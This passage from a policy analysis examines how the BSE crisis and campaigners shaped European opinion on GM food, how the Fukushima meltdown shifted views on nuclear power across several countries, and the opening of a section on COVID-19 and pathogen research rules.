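| Sweden | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | +4 |

With samples of this size, a change of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. Support fell clearly in most of the EU, but not in Austria, Denmark or Sweden, where it was already low.

Gaskell's best-known result is that opponents of GM food rose from 39 to 53 per cent of the "decided public", his term for people who answered all four questions in one of three common patterns. Opponents thought GM food useless, risky and immoral and did not want it encouraged. The other two groups supported it, either seeing no risk or accepting the risk. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent. Support fell more than opposition grew, and over half the sample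 fitted none of the three patterns in 1999.

Europeans had not turned against biotechnology in general. Among the decided public, opposition to using modified bacteria to make medicines rose only from 9 to 13 per cent, and opposition to genetic testing from 7 to 8 per cent.

The National Science Foundation's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2002) compares these results with surveys in North America. The American surveys took place in 1997 and 2000, a year later than the European ones. The figures below are percentages of people who agreed with each statement in the second round:

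| GM food is… | Europe (1999) | Canada (1999) | United States (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful | 46 | 57 | 69 |
| risky | 60 | 58 | 49 |
| morally acceptable | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| to be encouraged | 34 | 48 | 58 |

Americans' answers had hardly changed since 1997, except that the share calling GM food morally acceptable had fallen from 65 to 60 per cent. Support had dropped sharply in Europe and Canada.

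Only 44 per cent of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, against 40 per cent of Europeans, so greater scientific knowledge does not explain why Americans were calmer about GM food. They may have been calmer partly because they did not know what was in the shops. Most Americans did not know that GM food could be sold without a label, and about 85 per cent thought labels should be compulsory. Susanna Priest (2000), who ran the second American survey, called the usual picture of an unworried public "at once both accurate and misleading".

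### How distrust of beef reached soya

BSE told Europeans nothing about genes, but it told them something about the people who certified their food. Suppose someone thinks a new food has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and that regulators wrongly approve one harmful food in ten while approving every safe one. Once regulators approve the food, the chance that it is harmful falls to:

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 per cent

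If BSE convinces this person that regulators miss half of all harmful foods, the perceived risk rises to about 2.6 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how perceived risk could grow fivefold without any new information about soya. In this sense, the BSE disaster changed how people judged an unrelated technology, genetically modified food.

*Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* lists another failure, the contamination of blood supplies with HIV, which led to criminal convictions of officials in several countries. A policy scholar quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* traces much of Europe's resistance to "events that have no direct link to genetic engineering". Gaskell noticed that Europeans were roughly neutral about GM crops in the field but opposed to GM food, and suggested that BSE and other food scares had made them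 more sensitive about what they ate.

The timing shows that BSE was not enough by itself to reduce support for GM food. The first of the two surveys was carried out in October and November 1996, at least six months after Dorrell's statement. Any immediate effect of BSE was already in the figures by then, yet 52 per cent of Britons with an opinion still wanted GM food encouraged, more than in France or Germany. The fall in support did not match the spread of the disease either. Greece, which had the largest fall, did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001. Support also fell in Canada, which had no beef crisis in those years.

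Some of the disillusionment came earlier. Among Britons with an opinion, the share who expected biotechnology to improve life exceeded the share who expected it to make things worse by 53 percentage points in 1991, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. BSE could have contributed to the fall between 1991 and 1996, but the news about Dolly and Pusztai came too late to do so.

A comparison with the United States makes it more plausible that an event unrelated to GM food could turn Europeans against it. In the autumn of 2000 American companies recalled taco shells nationwide because they contained a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. This regulatory failure involved GM food itself, yet in Gallup polls support for biotechnology in farming and food was 51 per cent in 1999, 48 per cent in 2000 and 52 per cent in July 2001. Blizzard (2003), in *Genetically Altered Foods*, reports that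 the share of Americans who saw such food as a serious health hazard rose only slowly, from 27 per cent in 1999 to 34 per cent in 2003. Americans already had more confidence in their food regulators, however, and no case of serious illness from the maize was confirmed.

Europeans' distrust of technology and regulation in the 1990s faded faster than the opposition to GM food it had encouraged. According to *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (Nanowerk News, 2010), the crisis of confidence was no longer dominant by 2010, but views on GM food were still entrenched. In that year's Eurobarometer, 27 per cent of Europeans supported GM food and 57 per cent did not.

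### Campaigners who were ready

Opposition to genetic engineering in Europe was more than a decade old when GM soya arrived. In West Germany the Greens raised the issue in parliament in the 1980s, and activists founded a national network on genetic technology in 1986. Denmark passed a gene technology law the same year. Campaigners across Europe fought a genetically engineered growth hormone for dairy cows, and the EU suspended its use in 1990. That year the EU also adopted a directive that required approval for every release of a GM organism and gave national governments a vote. Because this directive was already in place, campaigners in 1999 only had to persuade enough governments to withhold their votes.

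When ships carrying genetically modified soya arrived, Greenpeace could meet them in port with banners, a prepared argument about labelling and existing press contacts. Groups could also put pressure on supermarkets, which lost little by dropping an ingredient that few customers wanted. In Greece, Gaskell links the collapse in support to an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. Campaigners could not have caused the BSE crisis or the cloning of Dolly the sheep, but they were able to explain to people what these events had to do with soya. Some AI campaigners now cite the case as a reason to organise before an incident occurs.

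The survey figures are some evidence for this account. Denmark and Austria, where GM crops had been controversial early, were already sceptical in 1996, and opinion there changed little. The largest falls in support were mostly in countries where it had been higher. But those countries also had further to fall, and support held up fairly well in Spain and Finland. The figures cannot show how much of the difference was due to campaigning.

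Campaigners denied that they were exploiting ignorance of risk. Haerlin and Parr (1999) wrote for Greenpeace, in *How to restore public trust in science*, that no scientific risk assessment could overcome a conflict with society's values. The surveys partly support this view. Half of those who supported GM food and saw no risk in it still agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 84 per cent of opponents said they dreaded the idea of it.

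### Benefits, trade and the press

The first GM crops saved farmers work and earned money for seed companies, but offered shoppers no noticeable benefit in taste or price. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) challenged the common view that the public had simply misjudged the risks, and put more weight on the lack of benefits. This explains very well why Europeans accepted GM medicines but rejected GM food. It also fits the case of a GM tomato purée, clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals, which sold well in British supermarkets from 1996 until the uproar over Pusztai. But Americans were eating the same soya, which benefited them no more, and 69 per cent of them called GM food useful. The lack of benefits made GM food easy to reject, but it does not explain why people rejected it in some places and not others.

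The favourite explanation in Washington for Europe's resistance to GM food is trade interests. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* puts American food exports at $46 billion, about a third of them grown from GM seed, and warns that Europe could use its "precautionary principle" as a protectionist tool. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty should not prevent action against a possible serious harm. European maize growers did gain when American maize lost its market. But Europe went on importing GM soya for animal feed, and the moratorium also hurt European biotechnology companies. Protectionism may help explain why some governments were slow to end the moratorium, but it can't explain why Portuguese shoppers changed their minds.

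Press coverage is harder to assess, because newspapers both responded to public concern and increased it. The British press campaign of February 1999 was exceptionally intense, yet support fell by about as much in Belgium, Portugal and France as in Britain. American coverage of agricultural biotechnology grew more than eightfold between 1997 and 2000, while attitudes there barely changed. The amount of coverage therefore mattered less than what readers already believed about the people reassuring them. Belgians had a further reason for alarm, because dioxin was found in the country's chickens and eggs in the spring of 1999, months before the second survey.

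Trust is the best single explanation of the gap between Europe and the United States, though it explains more when combined with the others. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments* cites research on such a "trust gap". Europeans who doubted their regulators were offered an unlabelled food that had no benefit for them, and organised groups gave them a way to refuse it.

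### Justified caution or a costly mistake

Critics of the European response point out that scientists have found no unique risk in eating GM food. They also point to the lost benefits of growing GM crops. *Exploring Factors Affecting the Acceptance of Genetically Edited Food Among Youth* cites a review of 147 studies, which found that on average GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent, raised farmers' profits by 68 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The European response may also have harmed people outside Europe. Blizzard notes that some African countries refused American GM maize during a famine, partly because they feared losing exports to Europe.

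Those averages overstate what Europe gave up, since they include many poorer countries where insects destroy more of the harvest. Defenders of caution also judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Gaskell writes that Europe had done little research on the health and environmental effects when the imports began, and that its regulations were still in dispute. In October 1999 the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* criticised the narrow remit of British regulators and the official view of public opinion. Later evidence partly supported the environmental worries. In British field trials published in 2003, GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife than conventional crops did, although GM maize left more.

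It was reasonable in 1999 to demand labels and a pause in approvals to write better rules, especially for people whom officials had just misled about beef. Five years without approvals is much harder to defend, because by the end governments were no longer waiting for any particular evidence. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, but it did not decide whether GM food was safe.

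### The new law on gene editing

The EU replaced its 1990 directive with a stricter one in 2001, before modern gene editing existed. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same rules as older genetically modified crops, such as the soya of 1996. The European Commission proposed to change this in July 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026.

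The new law, Regulation 2026/1388, covers two methods. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, and cisgenesis adds genetic material from a plant it could naturally cross with. *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that the law divides the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the GM rules once officials have verified their status. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label, according to the European Commission. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* reports that governments may ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and that organic farmers may not use either category. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as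 Monsanto's soya, remain under the old law.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. The Commission must first adopt the detailed rules, and it asked the public for evidence on them until late September 2026. European farm organisations welcomed the law as a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The French campaign group Inf'OGM (2026) called it the deregulation of the vast majority of "new GMOs". No event triggered the law, which took three years of ordinary lawmaking and came three decades after the first soya ships.

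## The Fukushima meltdown

The meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 is an unusually well-documented case of a disaster changing opinion about a technology, because several research teams had surveyed people about nuclear power in the years before it. Support fell in most of the countries polled, but the size of the fall was a poor predictor of what governments did next. China went on building reactors even though people near one Chinese reactor turned sharply against nuclear power, and the Swiss government decided to give up nuclear power although Swiss opinion changed only moderately.

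### Deaths from the tsunami, the evacuation and the radiation

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan set off a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors had survived the earthquake, but the water cut off the power for their cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions released radioactive material. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave and later widened the zone. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

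The earthquake and tsunami killed around 19,000 people, according to *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022). The nuclear plant did not cause these deaths.

The evacuation also killed people, including elderly patients whom rescuers moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as stress and interrupted medical care. That figure is somewhat higher than the toll of the nuclear evacuation, because it includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami.

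Radiation from the meltdown has killed very few people, perhaps none. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer. *Changes in Risk Perception of the Health Effects of Radiation*, which draws on the prefecture's health survey, describes the evacuees' exposure as limited. In 2021 the United Nations committee on radiation reported that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. There could still be a rise in cancer too small to detect.

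The evacuation therefore seems to have killed far more people than the radiation did. It may still have been the right decision, because doses would have been higher without it, and officials in March 2011 did not know how much radioactive material would escape.

Two independent Japanese inquiries concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and preventable. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, and the regulators had failed to prepare for a large tsunami on a coast where tsunamis were a known danger. If lax regulation in a rich and technically advanced country caused the accident, people elsewhere had more reason to worry about their own reactors than if a freak wave had caused it.

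### Opinion in Japan and Britain

*Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared five national surveys, each with a separate sample. Interviewers questioned 959 people in Japan in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011, four months after the accident. The British surveys covered 1,491 people in 2005, 1,822 in early 2010 and 2,050 in August 2011.

Japanese support fell on every question about nuclear power that both surveys asked in terms of acceptance or trust:

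| Percentage in Japan who agreed | January 2007 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| I would accept new plants if they helped to tackle climate change | just over 30 | just over 20 |
| I would support new plants if they were safer | 41 | 30 |
| Current rules are sufficient to control nuclear power | 19 | 9 |

These falls are too large to be due to chance, but Fukushima may not have caused all of them. In July 2007, six months after the first survey, an earthquake caused a leak of radioactive water at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Trust was also very low to begin with. Two workers had died in an accident at a uranium processing plant in 1999, and a steam explosion at the Mihama nuclear plant later killed four more.

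Other surveys confirm that the alarm in Japan was severe. In *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power in Japan after the Fukushima Disaster*, Earl (2013) notes that opposition to nuclear power was often close to 80 per cent in polls from 2011 and 2012. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation* describes a national survey in which people rated their anxiety about 51 hazards. A nuclear accident ranked 19th in 2008 and second in 2012.

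British opinion hardly changed. About a third of people had a favourable impression of nuclear power in all three surveys, and more than half would accept new plants to tackle climate change. A question about the future of nuclear power gave these percentages:

| What Britain should do | 2005 | 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants than it has now | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| Replace existing plants as they wear out | 34 | 29 | 21 |
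| Run existing plants but not replace them | 34 | 33 | 21 |
| Shut all plants now | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Don't know or none of these | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The first two rows add up to 43, 46 and 44 per cent in favour of keeping nuclear power for the long term, which is no real change. The apparent fall in opposition after the accident is doubtful. The 2011 figures add up to only 90 per cent, so some answers are missing or misprinted. The 2011 survey was also online, while interviewers had visited people at home for the earlier ones.

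The British result was surprising because in 2008 Nick Pidgeon and other British researchers had described public support as fragile and warned that a major accident could revive old fears, possibly making them stronger. Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that the British blamed the earthquake and tsunami, which both seemed unlikely in Britain, and were reassured by the absence of radiation deaths. That is plausible, but British respondents were not asked in the surveys what they thought had caused the accident. After Chernobyl, other researchers had found that attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether people blamed that reactor or the technology in general. Each may influence the other, since people who already like nuclear power have a motive to prefer an explanation that does not blame the technology.

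### Surveys in China and Switzerland

A stronger reaction appeared in Lianyungang, a Chinese city beside the Tianwan plant, the Chinese nuclear plant closest to Fukushima. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, surveyed 300 people there in August 2008 and a separate sample of 368 between 30 March and 7 April 2011. They combined the answers to 27 questions into scores from 1 to 5:

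| Average score | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Trust in government | 3.15 | 2.81 |

Perceived risk rose almost to the top of the scale, but acceptance fell by much less. On general questions, such as whether China should use nuclear power, support fell by 23 to 36 percentage points while opposition rose by only 6 to 11, because many former supporters became neutral. But opposition to having a nuclear plant in respondents' own city rose by 41 points. Acceptance fell most among people who lived within 20 kilometres of the plant, although before the accident they had been among the nearby residents more willing to accept it.

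The second survey took place within a month of the accident, while it was still receiving heavy news coverage. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports a third survey in the same area three years after the accident. Acceptance, trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit had all partly recovered, but people remained more opposed to a plant in their own city than they had been before the accident. They had also become less tolerant of serious incidents. Wu's broader Chinese study, *Public acceptance of constructing coastal/inland nuclear power plants in post-Fukushima China*, found only a slight fall in acceptance just after Fukushima and a recovery four years later.

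In Lianyungang, acceptance recovered most in the groups where it had fallen most. The most frightened people may have calmed down, but chance could also explain part of this pattern. When researchers divide a few hundred people into groups, chance makes some of the falls look larger than they were, and those groups will tend to show a recovery in the next survey even if nobody has changed their mind.

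The Swiss studies cover a smaller area but measure change better, because the researchers asked the same people the same questions each time. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people five months before the accident and again directly after it. Acceptance and trust both fell. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people through a third round in October 2011. The average change was moderate, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. The two samples probably overlap, so the results should not be treated as independent.

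*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) reports on a third Swiss panel, of 561 people interviewed about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk in nuclear power than before, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents. The main explanation was that they now saw fewer benefits. The debate may have persuaded them that Switzerland could manage without reactors, or they may have turned against nuclear power first and then revised their view of its benefits to match. The survey in Lianyungang gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, since people there also reported fewer benefits within weeks of the accident, even though it had not changed how much electricity China needed.

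Swiss opinion of nuclear energy recovered slowly. In a yearly survey of about 700 people, worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011 on a ten-point scale. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports three later surveys of 657 to 1,013 people. On a scale from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against), the average attitude to nuclear energy was 2.9 in 2012 and 2013 and 2.8 in 2014. The 2014 drop is statistically significant but tiny, and because none of the three surveys was done before the accident, they can't show how far opinion still was from its earlier level.

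### The dispute over distance

Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used a Gallup poll from 42 countries to study why support for nuclear power fell more in some countries than in others. They found that it fell more where governments put pressure on the media and in countries farther from Japan, and less where nuclear power supplied more of the electricity. They thought that people farther away had less accurate information and were therefore more afraid.

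The poll measured changes in opinion by asking people to recall their earlier views. Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, interviewers asked people for their current view of nuclear power, then whether they had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and finally what their view had been before the earthquake.

*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) reanalysed the same poll and found the opposite effect of distance. Its sample of 23,331 people in 41 countries excluded Japan. Overall support for nuclear power fell from 51 to 46.5 per cent, with smaller falls farther from Japan. The paper's model estimated that, among otherwise similar people, the accident cut the odds of supporting nuclear power by about 78 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Finland and 30 per cent in Brazil.

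They used a multilevel model, which treats the respondents as members of countries instead of as 23,331 unrelated individuals. This matters because everyone in a country is the same distance from Fukushima and has the same press laws. About 21 per cent of the variation in support for nuclear power lay between countries, and the average country had 569 respondents. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the information in the poll about differences between countries:

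1 + (569 − 1) × 0.21 ≈ 120

For comparing average support across countries, the 23,331 respondents provide only about as much information as 194 independent people (23,331 ÷ 120). Ignoring this will make many national factors appear statistically significant when they are not.

The effects of press freedom and of a country's reliance on nuclear power disappeared in the multilevel model. The effect of distance was no longer significant when Latré and colleagues left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Those places were close to the accident, but they also had very high support for nuclear power beforehand (84 per cent in China and 87 per cent in South Korea), so they had more support to lose. The largest fall, 19 points, was in Iraq. Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia.

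In *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) used polls taken between 1996 and 2016 instead of recalled opinions. They calculated the share of supporters among people who took a side, and found that the accident lowered it by about 10 percentage points on average. They argue that people in the Gallup poll exaggerated how much their views had changed, but the averages do not support this, since the Gallup poll shows a fall of less than 5 points. The two figures cover different countries and use different measures, so neither can be used to correct the other.

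Distance had no significant effect in the historical polls. The paper contradicts itself on the direction of the estimate. The coefficient implies a smaller fall farther from Japan, but the text also says that the reaction was more negative farther away. The three results compare as follows:

| Study | Data | Effect of greater distance from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Recalled change in 42 countries | Larger fall |
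| Latré and colleagues | The same poll, 41 countries | Smaller fall, but not significant without Japan's neighbours |
| Bauer and colleagues | Polls before and after, 28 countries | Not significant |

The third study cannot resolve the disagreement between the first two, because none of its 28 countries is in East Asia, where the effect of distance seems to come from.

Bauer and colleagues proposed that a country's memory of earlier accidents shapes its response to a new one. Across 11 countries, the fall in support for nuclear power after Chernobyl correlated strongly with the fall after Fukushima (r = 0.84), and Italy had the largest fall both times. With only 11 countries, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.96. The correlation also does not show that memory is the cause, because a country with a strong anti-nuclear movement or an excitable press would probably react strongly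 to both accidents even if nobody remembered the first. The evidence is weaker for their other main explanation, the growth in support between 1996 and 2010, because its effect changes direction depending on which countries are in the sample.

The safest conclusion is that support for nuclear power fell almost everywhere, but by very different amounts, and that nobody has found a simple national characteristic that predicts how much. Distance from the plant may have mattered in East Asia, where people could reasonably fear the fallout itself, but there is no good evidence that it mattered elsewhere.

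### Why Germany closed its reactors

Germany's response was the most dramatic outside Japan, but it returned the country to an earlier policy of phasing out nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000, and a 2002 law set limits that would have closed the last reactor in the early 2020s. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years.

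On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives for three months. The next day the government told operators to take the seven oldest reactors offline, and an eighth was already out of service. On 27 March Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time.

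The government asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission, made up of technical experts, found that German plants had better protection against floods and power cuts than Fukushima. An ethics commission of academics, church leaders and politicians recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

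Poortinga (2014) summarises the energy researcher Bettina Wittneben's explanation of Germany's reaction to the accident. She pointed to imminent elections, intense media coverage, trust in renewable energy, a long history of resistance to nuclear power, and the political influence of the Greens. She also thought that Germans saw the Japanese as similar to themselves, and so reasoned that any country's engineers could make the mistakes that Japanese engineers had made.

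Most of these advantages for opponents of nuclear power existed before the accident, which makes Germany a good example of Kingdon's policy window. Parliament had already passed the proposed law once. Subsidies had made wind and solar power a credible alternative. The Greens were a serious competitor for votes, and the state election was 16 days away. The 2010 extension had been unpopular, so Merkel could give it up with little political damage.

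Britain lacked most of this. Its voting system left the Greens with a single member of parliament, the government wanted new reactors to replace old ones and reduce emissions, and the nuclear regulator saw no reason to curtail the operation of existing plants. France kept its reactors too. China suspended approvals for new plants and tightened safety, but kept building those it had already approved. In Italy, which had closed its reactors after Chernobyl, about 94 per cent of voters in a June 2011 referendum rejected plans to build new ones.

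In May 2011 the Swiss government decided on a gradual phase-out, letting existing reactors run for the rest of their working lives but not replacing them. In February, before the meltdown, 51.2 per cent of voters in the canton of Bern had supported a replacement for their local plant, so even a moderate change in opinion could reverse the majority. In 2017, 58 per cent of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new reactors.

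Before Fukushima, Germany's Social Democrats and Greens had promised to undo the 2010 extension if they returned to power, but Merkel remained chancellor until 2021. The accident therefore probably brought the reactor closures forward by years, and it certainly explains why eight reactors stopped in 2011. It is less clear that the accident changed Germany's eventual policy.

German opinion had shifted again by the time the last nuclear plants closed, after a recent shock in gas prices. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent called the final closures a mistake and 34 per cent supported them.

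### The cost of closing reactors

Closing a reactor also causes deaths if coal replaces it. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. Their 2019 working paper put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 puts it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

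Supporters of the phase-out can object that these figures leave out the benefit of avoiding an accident. A rough calculation shows how large that benefit would have to be. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation, clean-up and dismantling at Fukushima would cost about $190 billion. Suppose that an accident in Germany would cost four times as much, or $760 billion. To justify a cost of $12 billion a year, the yearly chance of such an accident would have to be:

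12 ÷ 760 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 per cent

About ten reactors closed between 2011 and 2017, so the break-even rate is roughly one accident per 630 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for over 14,000 reactor-years, with accidents on this scale at two plants, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years. The closures would therefore have been worthwhile only if German reactors were about 11 times as dangerous as the world's reactors had been, or about three times at the low end of the published range. The calculation ignores nuclear waste and the distress of people who have to leave their homes.

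A better objection is that the estimate assumes Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. The promise to replace nuclear power helped sustain political support for renewable energy, and Germany might have built less without that promise. But Germany could have closed its coal plants first and its reactors later, and nothing about the tsunami required the reverse. The evidence that the order of closures caused deaths is strong, even if the exact number is uncertain.

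Stopping Japan's reactors caused harm through higher electricity prices as well as pollution. Power companies bought more imported fuel and raised their charges. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, which caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered only Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28 per cent of the population, so the national total may have been higher. They concluded that the decision to stop the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

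That comparison has weaknesses. It used an early count of about 1,200 deaths from the evacuation, which is lower than the prefecture's present figure. World fuel prices also affected Japanese electricity bills. And Japan had a better reason than Germany to stop its reactors for a time, because the inquiries had found that its safety rules were inadequate for an earthquake-prone country. The deaths are a stronger argument against keeping the reactors idle for many years afterwards than against the original shutdown.

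Poortinga and Aoyagi cite an estimate that replacing Japan's nuclear power with fossil fuels in the long term would raise carbon dioxide emissions by 60 to 250 million tonnes. Before the accident, the government had planned to raise the nuclear share of electricity from 26 per cent to nearly 50 per cent by 2030, largely to reduce emissions.

### Japan's slow return to nuclear power

By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors were offline. When the government allowed two to restart that summer, it faced mass protests. In September it announced a plan to end nuclear power before 2040, but weakened it within days. Three months later voters elected Shinzō Abe, who favoured nuclear power. In 2013 the government introduced stricter safety standards that each reactor had to meet before restarting.

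Opinion recovered partly but not completely. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* compares online surveys of 829 people in 2010, 1,102 in 2013 and 1,471 in 2016. These percentages strongly disagreed with building more nuclear plants to reduce the use of fossil fuels:

| | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku, the region that includes Fukushima | 11.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 |
| Rest of Japan | 8.0 | 24.2 | 17.9 |

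Outside Tohoku, strong opposition rose by 16.2 points and then fell by 6.3, so about two-fifths of the increase had disappeared five years after the accident. In Tohoku about half had disappeared, but the 2010 survey included so few people there that the margin of error for the region was almost 15 points.

The paper also states that concern about nuclear safety had returned to pre-disaster levels by 2016. Its data cannot support this, because the 2010 survey had no question about nuclear safety to provide a baseline. Outside Tohoku, the share who were concerned or very concerned fell from 66.5 per cent in 2013 to 54.9 per cent in 2016. In 2016, 54 per cent still distrusted TEPCO to manage nuclear safety.

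The same surveys contain some evidence of a ripple effect. In 2013 about half of the respondents said that the government's handling of the accident had made them see climate change as a greater risk, and by 2016 about 30 per cent said so. Distrust may have spread from reactors to an unrelated problem, much as distrust over beef had spread to genetically modified soya in Europe. But respondents were again recalling how their views had changed, and the question itself suggested the connection.

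Support for restarting existing reactors recovered more than support for building new ones. In a February 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 51 per cent favoured restarts and 42 per cent opposed them, the first majority in favour since the accident. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported fuel expensive, so concern about electricity bills may have contributed as much to the change as fading memories of the accident.

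Local opinion was more doubtful, as it had been in Lianyungang. TEPCO owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Reuters reported that in a 2025 prefectural survey, 60 per cent of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The prefecture's governor and assembly approved the restart anyway.

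TEPCO restarted the plant's No. 6 reactor early in 2026, the first reactor it had run since the disaster. This brought the number of restarted reactors in Japan to 15, compared with 54 in operation before the accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the restart helped Japan meet its electricity demand during a global oil crisis.

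The obstacles in 2026 were mostly practical. *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how delays at several reactors and a data scandal had held up the government's nuclear plans by September. In November TEPCO postponed the restart of the No. 7 reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa by more than a year because construction of an anti-terrorism facility was behind schedule, according to *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (Haberler, 2026). Spent fuel may prove a harder problem. Yamaguchi reports that the cooling pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years, and Japan still has no permanent site for the waste.

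## The COVID-19 pandemic and rules for pathogen research

COVID-19 killed more than 1,500 times as many people as the World Health Organization (WHO) expects Chernobyl to kill. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, but the main treaty prompted by COVID-19 was still not open for signature in December 2026, seven years after the first known cases. The virus may have escaped from a laboratory, so the pandemic also raised the narrower question of how to regulate pathogen research. The United States has changed its rules on risky pathogen research considerably, but most of the change came more than five years after the outbreak.

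### Counting the deaths

Governments had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. Many countries tested few people or kept incomplete records, so researchers prefer to estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Estimates that include later years go as high as 35 million. Excess deaths include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and the count is lower where lockdowns prevented other deaths, such as those on the roads.

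### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. In June 2024, while those talks continued, they revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The revision created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. The revision took effect in September 2025, but the United States had rejected it.

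The Pandemic Agreement passed in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. It does not let the WHO change national laws or impose travel bans or vaccine mandates. Matthew Kavanagh of Georgetown University called its passage remarkable but said rich countries had weakened some key elements until they were closer to suggestions. The United States had announced its withdrawal from the WHO that January and took no part in the final negotiations.

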